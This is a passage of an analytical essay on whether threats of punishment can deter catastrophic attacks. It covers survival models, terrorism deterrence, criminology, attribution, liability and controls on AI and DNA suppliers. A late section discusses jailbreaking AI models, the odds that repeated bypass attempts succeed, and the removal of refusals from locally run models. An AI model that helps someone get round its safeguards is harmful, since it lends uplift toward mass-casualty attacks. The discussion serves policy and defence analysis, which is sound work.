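His model has two inputs, E and P. E is the number of actors who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on the necessary scale. He puts E at about 2 for nuclear war, meaning the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known. P is the chance that any one of these actors sets off the catastrophe in a given year for any reason, including hatred, incompetence and bad design. Threats can reduce the accidental part of P only by making people more careful.

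One actor gets through one year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − P. If E actors behave independently, the chance that none of them does so in a year is 1 − P multiplied by itself E times. Over y years the multiplication happens E × y times, so the chance that civilisation survives is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(E·y)

Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, the point by which a catastrophe is as likely as not to have happened:

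median = ln 0.5 / (E · ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (E · P)

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is very close to −P when P is small. Only the product of E and P matters, so doubling the number of capable actors raises the risk as much as doubling each one's chance of acting.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, gives examples in which each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of acting each year. With 3,000 capable actors the median is 231 years. With 30,000 it is 23. (Bostrom's one in a million is the share of people who are undeterrable, whereas Sotos's is a yearly chance for someone who already has the means. The two figures look alike but measure different things.)

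The median can make the danger seem more distant than it is. In this model, the risk reaches 1 per cent after about one-seventieth of the median time, which is four months for 30,000 actors. Few governments would accept a 1 per cent chance of civilisation ending that soon.

But one more actor makes little difference once many already exist. Sotos calculates that the 3,001st shortens median survival time by 28 days and the 30,001st by less than seven hours. He uses this to argue that a hostile superintelligence would add little to a danger that people had already created. It also follows that keeping the capability from a given number of people gains far more time when few others have it. Stopping 3,000 people from joining an existing 3,000 preserves more than a century of median survival time, compared with about two years if 30,000 already have the capability.

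### What perfect deterrence would buy

Sotos does not separate the part of P that threats could remove from the part they could not, so the proportions here are invented. Suppose that 90 per cent of P comes from people whom a good enough threat would stop, and that the state deters all of them every year. That leaves a chance of one in ten million per actor. The first two rows below are Sotos's figures, and the last two apply his formula to the smaller chance.

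| Capable actors | Deterrence | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | none | 231 years |
| 30,000 | none | 23 years |
| 30,000 | perfect for the deterrable 90% | 231 years |
| 300,000 | perfect for the deterrable 90% | 23 years |

Perfect deterrence would delay catastrophe by roughly two centuries in this example, so threats are useful even though a minority cannot be deterred. But once the state has deterred everyone it can, harsher sentences and better detectives have no further effect, while the number of capable actors can keep rising. A tenfold rise would cancel the entire gain. If 99 per cent of P were deterrable, it would take a hundredfold rise.

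AI might increase E quickly by making expert help available to anyone. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum post, argues that for several technologies, even human-level help from AI could let non-state groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Sotos likewise expects the danger to come from narrow software for biology, well before superintelligent AI.

Even slow, steady growth in E shortens the median survival time. By Sotos's formula, if E grows at a rate r, a median of m years shrinks to ln(1 + r·m)/r. Suppose the 30,000 actors increase by 10 per cent a year. Without deterrence the median falls from 23 years to 12, and with perfect deterrence it falls from 231 to 32. Perfect deterrence therefore multiplies the median by less than three, compared with ten when the number of actors is constant.

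### How far to trust the model

Sotos's formula assumes that the actors are independent, that E and P stay constant, that the first success ends civilization, and that nobody learns from failures. All of these assumptions are false to some degree. Some make the formula overstate the risk, and others make it understate the risk.

People who could cause a catastrophe do not decide independently, because they work together in laboratories, belong to movements and read the same news. If an attack takes a team of five, all five must agree to it and keep it secret, so an attempt is much less likely than if each of them could act alone. But one attack can also inspire others. Bostrom expects that the destruction of one city would give many more people the idea, making a second attack more likely than the first was.

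A constant P also ignores that the danger may come from particular people who would act as soon as they could. In that case, the risk would be greatest just after a capability became widely available. If nothing happened in the first few years, we could reasonably conclude that the people who already had the means were mostly harmless and watch the newcomers instead. Under Sotos's assumptions, a decade without a catastrophe doesn't change the risk in the next.

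The most important assumption is that a single successful attack ends civilisation. This does not hold even for "easy nukes", since the first bomb would leave nearly every city standing. In an earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalise, each released germ killed about half the population, so extinction took a long series of releases. If 30,000 actors each had a one-in-a-million chance of success per year, successful attacks would come about 33 years apart on average. If civilisation could recover from each one, it would have a generation to build defences, watch suspects or control materials. Sotos also leaves out the effect of near misses, which seem more likely than not to come before a success, since people attempting something difficult usually fail a few times. Near misses would give a society warning, though it might not act on it.

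Sotos treats E as a balance between attack and defence, so a good vaccine, for example, reduces the number of people who count as capable. But he doubts that defences would bring E to zero for long, because attackers can switch weapons and each weapon may need its own defence. Even a ready defence fails if a government is slow to decide to use it.

The figures of 231 and 23 years are therefore poor forecasts, but the ratio between them is more reliable. While attempts remain rare and roughly independent, ten times as many capable people will make about ten times as many attempts, unless the newcomers are much less inclined to make one. They could be less inclined, but they could also be more inclined, because years of training may weed out unstable people, and a tool that removed the need for training would remove that filter.

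### Differences between people and uncertainty about them

Sotos gives every actor the same P. He claims that his numbers are a best case, because letting P vary around its average would always make survival less likely. This is true if P varies between people in known ways, but false if everyone shares the same P and the spread reflects our uncertainty about its value.

If two actors each have a 0.1 chance of acting in a given year, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If one is harmless and the other has a 0.2 chance, the average is the same, but the chance that neither acts is 1 × 0.8, or 0.80. The difference between the actors slightly lowers the chance of survival.

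Now suppose the two people are equally likely to act, but we don't know how likely. There is an even chance that both are harmless and an even chance that each has a 0.2 probability of acting. If both are harmless, neither acts. Otherwise, the probability that neither acts is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The average of 1 and 0.64 is 0.82, so this uncertainty raises the probability of survival above 0.81.

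With many actors and small chances, the first effect almost vanishes. Sotos's 2021 paper shows in an appendix that a person with three times the usual P counts as three people, provided that nobody's P is above about 0.1. The second effect becomes very large. If 30,000 actors are each known to have a P of one in a million, the chance of surviving a century is 5 per cent. If there is an even chance that they are all at zero or all at two in a million, it is just over 50 per cent. The higher figure isn't especially comforting, since it averages a world with no risk and one that almost certainly doesn't last the century. But using a single best guess for P in the formula will overstate the chance of disaster.

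Individual differences matter because they make the average easy to misjudge. Sotos gives the example of 2,755 actors who each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the median time until a catastrophe 251 years. If just one of them instead has a 15 per cent chance each year, the median falls to 4.2 years. Surveying the other 2,754 would not reveal this risk. The people who cannot be deterred would probably resemble the exception, so we can learn little about P from the character of the typical biologist.

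### Is destructive power really spreading?

The model takes E as given, and some critics see no sign that it is rising. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the common warning that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking. He has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the heavier weapons needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

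Kelly's version is hard to reconcile with the fact that a pilot can crash a full airliner, though an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might once have killed as many people. Hanson's complaint is still a good one, because if individuals had been steadily gaining the power to kill, someone should be able to plot the increase.

A flat trend line is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, such as a black ball. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's knowledge was accurate for the explosives he knew, but it didn't extend to the atomic bomb. The example shows that informed people can miss an enormous new source of destruction, but not that the next one will be cheap, since the atomic bomb was very expensive.

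Nielsen calls a simple and cheap route to catastrophe a "recipe for ruin". He argues that such recipes could exist even though nature hasn't stumbled on one, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the subject can search in the right place. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He doesn't think anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because they concern all the technologies we might ever invent. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on its surroundings. For example, a fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, and a germ is less dangerous to people who are immune.

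Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. It is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more government might prevent against an unlikely disaster that more government might cause. This is a reason not to build a police state because of a thought experiment, but it doesn't weaken the argument about threats, because whether a threat deters someone doesn't depend on whether the alternatives are worse.

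### The four premises

Taken together, Bostrom's and Sotos's reasoning needs four things to be true:

1. Some people cannot be deterred.
2. Very many people are capable of causing a catastrophe.
3. The authorities do not intercept their attempts.
4. One success, or a few, would be catastrophic.

Threatened punishment is not enough if some people cannot be deterred. If very many people are able to cause a catastrophe, rules meant to keep the means out of their hands have already failed. Interception is the last form of external coercion, and without it, the attempts that punishment and rules fail to prevent would cause harm on an intolerable scale.

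Weakening several premises a little can do as much as demolishing one. Go back to the 30,000 actors with perfect deterrence of the deterrable, and a median of 231 years. Suppose that police stop nine attempts in ten, and that defences keep nine in ten of the rest from becoming catastrophes. The median rises a hundredfold, to about 23,000 years, although neither measure is close to perfect. (These proportions are invented too. The multiplication also assumes that the measures fail independently, when an attacker clever enough to evade the police may be the one who has thought hardest about the defences.)

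Each rival view denies at least one of the premises. Advocates of defence deny that a successful attack must be catastrophic, since vaccines or protected buildings, for example, could limit the harm. Advocates of surveillance argue that attempts can be intercepted. Bostrom agrees, but leaves open whether so much surveillance would be desirable overall. People who would control suppliers deny that very many people must become capable of an attack, at least while an attack depends on something scarce.

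Two objections concern the minority of people who cannot be deterred. The astronomer Milan Ćirković denies that the size of this minority is fixed and proposes shrinking it through deradicalisation, though Bostrom expects that even halving it would reduce the risk by far less than half. Supporters of deterrence deny that most people able to carry out such an attack cannot be deterred by punishment.

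## The argument that threats can still reach individuals and small groups

After September 11, 2001, the American government concluded that threats were useless against terrorists. Its reasons resembled Bostrom's for thinking that some people cannot be deterred: terrorists seemed irrational, they were willing to die, and they had no fixed location to retaliate against. In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) replied that each of these reasons was weaker than it looked. Sin (2024) observes in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that most of the research began as a reaction to the same attacks. It therefore deals mainly with armed groups, and how much of it applies to a person acting alone is a separate question.

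### The people around an attacker

A large attack depends on the people who carry it out, but also on recruiters, fundraisers, people who arrange travel and documents, and a government or population that lets the group operate. Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, thought the prospects of deterring a leader like Osama bin Laden were poor. But some of the men who sent him money had comfortable lives, families and reputations to protect, so a government could still frighten them.

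Hosts can also have a lot to lose. In 1998 Turkey massed troops on the Syrian border because Syria was sheltering Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish armed group PKK. Turkey didn't have to change Öcalan's mind, because Syria expelled him. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya a few months later.

The timing of a threat also matters. A plot can take years, and at the start nobody knows whether it will come to anything. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a participant will drop out at any stage where the risk of punishment outweighs the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. In symbols, he drops out when

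q · C > s · B

where q is the chance of detection and punishment at that stage, C is how bad the punishment would be for him, s is the chance that the plot will succeed, and B is what success is worth to him. Suppose B is 100. On the morning of the attack, with an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected punishment has to exceed 80 to stop him. At the outset, with a 10 per cent chance, anything above 10 will do. Police find early preparations harder to detect, but they can also achieve the same effect with a much smaller threat.

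This helps with people who are only moderately committed. If B is 10,000, the expected punishment at the outset has to exceed 1,000, and probably no court can impose that. Davis and Jenkins were so pessimistic about highly committed people that they called deterrence "too limiting and too naive" as a concept for the war on terrorism. They preferred the term "influence", which they used for methods ranging from bribes and persuasion to destroying one group as a warning to the next.

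### Threatening a cause

Someone willing to die for a cause presumably cares what happens to it afterwards, so Trager and Zagorcheva propose threatening the cause. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. The Philippine army overran the group's main camp in 2000, but it kept fighting. The group had also let foreign militants, including some linked to al-Qaeda, train in its camps.

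After September 11, the United States threatened to put the MILF on its list of terrorist organisations and to withdraw $30 million meant for the region unless the group cut its ties with foreign militants. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its regional ally, Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that supported itself largely by kidnapping.

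The United States and the Philippines used force against Abu Sayyaf itself instead of making it an offer. In 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived. Two of the three hostages the troops had come to free died, and the group moved to another island and resumed bombing.

Trager and Zagorcheva consider the MILF a good test because the group had shown its willingness to help al-Qaeda by doing so before, and because the American threat was sudden. These are fair reasons, but the threat came with money and the prospect of a peace deal, and we can't tell how much each contributed. The MILF also wanted something a government could grant. It signed a final peace agreement with Manila in 2014, and its leader later headed the regional government.

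Later events weakened their other main case. In 1996, after an Israeli bombardment that drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes, the armed movement Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva thought the bargain was still holding when they wrote. In July 2006 Hezbollah raided across the border, and during the 34-day war that followed it fired about 4,000 rockets into Israel. It then mostly held its fire until October 2023. Preventing rocket attacks for years at a time is a considerable achievement, but preventing mass killing would require far more reliable deterrence.

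Trager and Zagorcheva concede, as Schelling did, that threats can't stop an enemy who wants exactly the opposite of what the threatening state wants. For the United States, they put only parts of al-Qaeda in this class. They also warn that a threatened group may hold off attacking to prepare a bigger attack, so the threat seems to be working until that attack comes.

A government facing many groups also lacks the resources to punish them all. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that it promise to concentrate its punishment on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, and none can trust the rest to hold back or attack together. The scheme is ingenious for a few dozen organisations that watch one another, but it would do little to deter thousands of strangers and nothing to deter a person who intends to commit the worst attack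 of all.

### Fear of failure

Davis and Jenkins found that even hardened terrorists disliked operational risk, the chance that an attack would fail. Someone willing to die in a successful attack may not be willing to die in a failed one. Even modest defences can exploit this if attackers can't predict when they will fail. If a building has four guarded doors and one unguarded one, attackers will use the unguarded door. But if guards stop a third of intruders at random, attackers can't plan around them, and every attempt carries the same risk of a pointless death.

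Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because it thought them easier targets than better-guarded buildings in the Middle East. Critics take this as proof that defences merely move attacks elsewhere. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that a group gains less from attacking when defences force it to choose targets it values less. But al-Qaeda and its affiliates kept trying to blow up aircraft in 2006, 2009 and 2010, when few civilian targets were better protected. All three plots failed, so the defences worked even though they hadn't deterred the plotters.

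Attackers might also be deterred by the fear that a successful attack would harm their own people. Davis and Jenkins proposed that the United States encourage public discussion in the Middle East of what a contagious disease would do there, though the idea divided their research team. A disease released in America would spread abroad and kill great numbers of people in poor countries with few doctors. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection on biological weapons, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal similarly argue that the most transmissible germs are useless to a state because nobody could control them. This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on identifying or prosecuting the attacker. It should work on a militant with a people to defend, but someone who wants everyone to die would find the lack of control attractive.

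### Whether killing leaders frightens the rest

Some governments have killed a group's leaders one at a time to threaten the rest personally. Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, compared four killings of Taliban leaders and found that afterwards the group was less professional, succeeded less often, chose different targets, and had lower morale. Only some of this is deterrence, because a group that loses an experienced commander would probably perform worse even if his successor felt no fear.

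Other studies disagree about the effects of targeted killings. Carson (2017), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the War on Terror*, found only a few earlier quantitative studies of the American killings, and their results were mixed. Gruenewald (2017), in *Do Targeted Killings Increase or Decrease Terrorism*, cites several studies that report a deterrent effect, though a study of Palestinian violence did not. A year after an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in 2016, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Killing Mullah Mansour Work* found hardly any sign that the group was weaker. If the threat of death doesn't clearly restrain organised groups whose leaders want to survive, it probably won't do much to restrain people who don't want to survive.

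### What ordinary crime shows

Criminologists study individuals, and they have far more data. The standard survey, Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin found little reason to think that making long sentences longer prevents much crime.

One of the better tests of severity uses birthdays. In Florida, an offender who turns 18 moves from the juvenile courts to the adult ones and suddenly faces much harsher sentences. If severity mattered a great deal, offending should drop sharply that week. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that the odds of a felony arrest fell by about 2 per cent, and their data ruled out a fall of 11 per cent or more. (Young offenders may discount the future unusually heavily, so adults could respond more.)

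Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found a larger effect in California, where a third serious conviction could bring a sentence of 25 years to life. They compared people who already had two such convictions with people who had also been tried twice for such crimes but had only one qualifying conviction. The first group had 17 to 20 per cent fewer felony arrests. Severe punishment did deter them, but the state had to threaten decades in prison to get that result.

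The evidence on certainty includes a natural experiment in Buenos Aires. In July 1994 a bomb at a Jewish centre there killed 85 people, and the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks and hardly at all one or two blocks away. Extra policing usually has a smaller effect. In a 2022 review of experiments that sent extra police to high-crime spots, Anthony Braga and David Weisburd estimated that crime fell by about 16 per cent on average.

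Making punishment certain doesn't always work either. In a trial in Hawaii, judges jailed probationers immediately and briefly for every violation, and the probationers were 55 per cent less likely than a comparison group to be arrested for a new crime. When researchers repeated the scheme with about 1,500 people in four other states, they found no overall reduction in arrests.

It is unclear how much of this would apply to mass murder. Benjamin Hansen's study of drink-driving in Washington State compared drivers just above the legal alcohol limit with drivers just below it, and found that those just above, who faced the penalties, were about 17 per cent less likely to reoffend. Such a driver gains very little from the offence, since he could have taken a taxi, so a moderate penalty is enough to outweigh it. He also expects to survive, and he has already been punished once. A burglar learns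 the odds of being caught from his own arrests and those of his friends. Someone planning a mass killing may do it only once and expect to die, and he mostly has to guess the odds of being caught.

The Buenos Aires result is also partly a case of denial, because a thief who sees an officer beside the car expects the theft to fail. Nagin distinguishes between police whose presence discourages a crime and police who catch the offender later. The expectation of failure probably deters determined killers better than the threat of being caught later does, since they too want to succeed.

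There is little good evidence on whether punishment deters murder. In 2012 a National Research Council committee chaired by Nagin judged that decades of studies were of no use in determining whether the death penalty affects homicide. Policing looks more promising. Aaron Chalfin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that American cities prevent about one homicide a year for every 10 to 17 officers they add. This is good evidence that some killers respond to the police, but for catastrophic attacks even a fall of 75 per cent, as in Buenos Aires, would be far too small.

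Fear of capture can even make a group attack sooner. In March 1995, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo learned that police were about to raid it and released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway to disrupt the investigation.

### Tracing an attack to its source

Those responsible for an attack can be punished only if they can be identified. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two political scientists, argued in 2013 that identifying them is easier than people think, at least for nuclear terrorism, where the usual fear is that a hostile state will give terrorists a bomb and escape blame. Lieber and Press reviewed a decade of terrorist incidents and found that investigators usually identified the group behind attacks that killed many people. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally, investigators identified the group 97 per cent of the time.

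They argued that investigators who had identified the group could then identify its sponsor. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and only one sponsoring country, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would be about as reluctant to give away a bomb as to use one directly.

This is a strong argument about states. The 97 per cent figure needs more care, because it comes mostly from bombings and shootings, in which attackers often die at the scene or their group claims responsibility. The rest of the argument depends on there being very few suspects.

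Biological attacks are harder to trace, because victims fall ill days later and somewhere else, and at first nobody may realise there was an attack. In 1984 a religious commune in Oregon poisoned salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed careless food handlers, and the truth came out about a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI pursued the wrong scientist for years before it settled on Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist who killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared charges. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

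The FBI got as far as it did because it could narrow the search to people with access to one flask. It could not have narrowed the search this way if thousands of people had been able to make the material at home. Attribution therefore gets harder as the number of capable actors rises, which is when the argument for deterrence most depends on it.

Better science may recover some of the loss. In a public competition in 2020, the best computer programs matched engineered DNA to the laboratory that had designed it about four times in five. But the programs could only choose among laboratories whose earlier work was in the database, which would exclude a newcomer. Two essays in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection discuss attribution, though both are mainly about states. Gregory Lewis treats it as a partial deterrent, and Amanda Moodie Muldowney points out that naming a culprit has downsides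 for the victim and other countries as well as for the violator.

Cyber attacks fall somewhere in between. Governments took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, the destructive program that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017. Investigators are good at recognising the habits of large state groups because they have watched them for years. A first-time attacker has no such history, but is also more likely to make a basic mistake.

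Davis and Jenkins proposed making up for slow or uncertain proof by lowering the standard of evidence. The United States would announce that it would act on reasonable suspicion against any state or group that even tolerated terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. This might well make hosts more careful, but it also weakens the assurance that, as Schelling pointed out, has to come with a threat.

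### When the offender cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit also reaches people who harm others through carelessness. But a person or company whose assets are worth less than the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful, because no court can collect the full amount. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article.

In Shavell's model, someone who must pay for any harm he causes chooses how much to spend on safety, x, to minimise

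x + p(x) · min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, h is the harm and y is what he owns. If y is larger than h, he faces the whole loss and takes proper care. If y is smaller, he behaves as though the harm were only y.

Suppose a laboratory could spend $2 million on a precaution that removes a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The precaution prevents an expected $10 million in harm, so it is worth buying. But if the laboratory has only $500 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, and the precaution saves it an expected $500,000. Its owners will do better financially by skipping it. For a harm in the trillions, practically every company in the world is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages.

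Shavell's remedies for people who cannot pay for the harm they cause include compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, and rules that apply before any harm occurs, which is one reason for laws on AI developers. Prison partly solves the problem for individuals, because someone with no money can still lose his freedom. But punishment is limited, so an intentional mass killer is judgment-proof in a wider sense, because even losing all his assets and the rest of his life would not come close to matching the harm.

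### An attacker without accomplices

The strongest evidence for deterrence concerns the people around an attacker, such as bin Laden's donors or the government sheltering Öcalan. An attacker using AI could need fewer of them. If an AI model can explain a technique, find the errors in a plan and write the software, one person might do what once took a team with several specialists. A lone attacker has no specialists who might lose their nerve or give in to police threats. He also couldn't make a bargain like the MILF's with the government, because he has no rival group to inform on and may have no political demand.

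AI could make plots much easier to keep secret by replacing accomplices. Suppose that a plot needs nine accomplices, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of going to the police or giving the plot away by accident. If these chances are independent, the plot has a 39 per cent chance of staying secret (0.9⁹). If AI replaces five of the nine, that chance rises to 66 per cent. If AI replaces all nine, there are no accomplices left to leak the plot.

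If a company runs the model on its own computers, it might notice what the user is doing and report him, so he has exchanged nine possible informers for one. If he runs a model on his own machine, he avoids that risk too. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect that on the present course developers will openly release highly capable models, and that this would drastically increase the danger from malicious actors. The reply requires only that models can do a growing share of an accomplice's work, however much they can do today.

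Defenders of deterrence can answer that people who act alone are seldom as isolated as this suggests. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists who had acted alone or nearly so, and found that 64 per cent had told family or friends what they intended. Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", had no accomplices and posted bombs for 17 years. The FBI found him only after he insisted on publishing a manifesto and his brother recognised the style. The 64 per cent may be too high for the people who worry us most, because such a study misses those who tell nobody and either give up or commit a crime that passes for an accident. Even so, people who can use AI in place of helpers still have the wish to talk about their plans.

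An attacker also needs time, equipment, materials, somewhere to work and, often, paid services. If he runs a 2 per cent risk of discovery each week, the risk over 50 weeks is 64 per cent. AI would help him here too if it shortened the work by sparing him failed attempts, because the risk over 10 weeks is only 18 per cent. But he would still need someone to sell him the equipment and materials, which AI advice can't supply.

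The threat of punishment can still deter the seller, who has as much to lose as bin Laden's donors did. But the donors generally knew what they were paying for. A company that fills an ordinary-looking order for a stranger may not know that it is helping an attacker, and the threat won't make it refuse unless the law also requires it to find out who the buyer is and what he intends to do.

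## Controlling suppliers before a capability spreads

Some writers would defend against mass attacks mainly by coercing suppliers, including AI developers, the cloud companies that rent out computers, and the firms that make DNA to order. This works only while there are few suppliers, which for AI models may last only months.

### Deterrence for states, denial for everyone else

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat governments and terrorists as separate problems. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

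Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats to restrain states. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They might start by spying on it, then corrupt the training, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and in an extreme case bomb the building. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing to dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the AI superpowers' situation. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and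 allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

MAIM shares some of the conditions that helped nuclear deterrence work, since the largest data centres are hard to hide and have known owners. But it looks more dangerous in one respect, because it requires a state to strike first, based on what its spies believe a rival's computers are doing, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to human-level AI. They would rely mainly on international cooperation, with "perhaps" some carefully designed deterrence.

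Hendrycks and colleagues don't extend the threat to terrorists, whom they consider less predictable. They instead propose nonproliferation, covering chips, model weights and access.

Chip sellers would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also estimate its own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. Developers would need to secure model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues don't ask for security that could stop a superpower's spies, which they think would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They worry more about companies publishing the weights, and they want governments to agree to ban the release of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Companies that run models on their own computers would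 refuse dangerous requests and check who their customers are.

They don't want to license AI developers because they doubt officials could keep up with changing practice. They would have governments test the safeguards, and they would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm. Liability has the weakness Shavell identified, since no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Preventing the worst cases would therefore depend mostly on the testing.

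Rival states may cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical materials so that terrorists would not get them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to guard its own AI chips and models for the same reason, which is plausible because a terrorist with a dangerous pathogen threatens every government.

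### Slowing the spread of biological means

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had made a similar case for biology in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He thinks deterrence can work on governments and, to some degree, on extremists who want to coerce somebody. "Zealots", who want mass death itself, would stop only if they expected every method open to them to fail, and no government can yet guarantee that failure. He therefore wants to keep the means of mass killing away from them until better detection and protection are ready.

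In 2022 Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the laboratory skills to assemble a known virus but did not know which virus would start a new pandemic. In his view, well-meaning scientists who identify such viruses and publish the results would supply that knowledge. He proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the few kinds of experiment that could identify them, which he argues vaccine research doesn't need. The treaty would only have to bind reputable laboratories, since nobody would believe a rogue state's claim to have found such a virus without independent checks.

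Esvelt compares the risk that somebody releases an identified virus with the risk that it causes a pandemic naturally. He assumes that once scientists have identified a virus, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody releases it, which amounts to one expected release over a century. He also reports that nature is thought to contain more than a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses as there are severe pandemics in a typical century, so the chance that this particular virus would cause one naturally in that time is below 1 per cent. On these figures, identifying it would kill about a hundred people for each one it might save. Esvelt calls the 1 per cent conservative, but he bases it on a handful of past killers. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent a year, the harm and the benefit would roughly balance.

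Esvelt would also make institutions liable for work that contributes to a catastrophe, such as one that kills ten million people, and require them to insure against that liability. He accepts that no insurer could cover a whole pandemic, so he would cap the coverage. Even then, a professional would have to put a yearly price on a risk that laboratories now mostly ignore.

The most concrete chokepoint is synthetic DNA, which researchers order from commercial firms. Members of an industry group compare orders with known hazards and check their customers' backgrounds. When Esvelt wrote, membership was voluntary and the group supplied an estimated 80 per cent of the world market. A determined buyer needs only one firm that doesn't check, so screening 80 per cent of sales may stop far fewer than 80 per cent of attackers. Esvelt therefore wants governments to make screening universal, and to require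 machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory to clear each order with an outside service. He forecasts that this could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, but concedes that well-resourced groups would get around the controls.

### What an AI company can do

In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a limited group. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it feared how the model could be used in cyber attacks. A staged release like this can give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before most attackers have the same tool.

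Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on the public version. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. It says perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company at present. It therefore monitors how people use the model and keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate and stop jailbreak attempts.

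Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before the first success. The protection this gives depends on how many attempts one person gets. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 works. Someone who can try 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. If the company closes his account after ten suspicious requests, his chance is 0.1 per cent, as long as an identity check stops him from opening new accounts. Such checks can also reduce the burden on honest users, because a company can give a verified virologist help that it would refuse to an anonymous newcomer.

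None of this works against someone who runs the model on his own machine, where he can remove the refusals.

### The rules that bind developers

The European Union can impose the largest fines. Article 101 of its AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a measure for frontier developers, SB 315.

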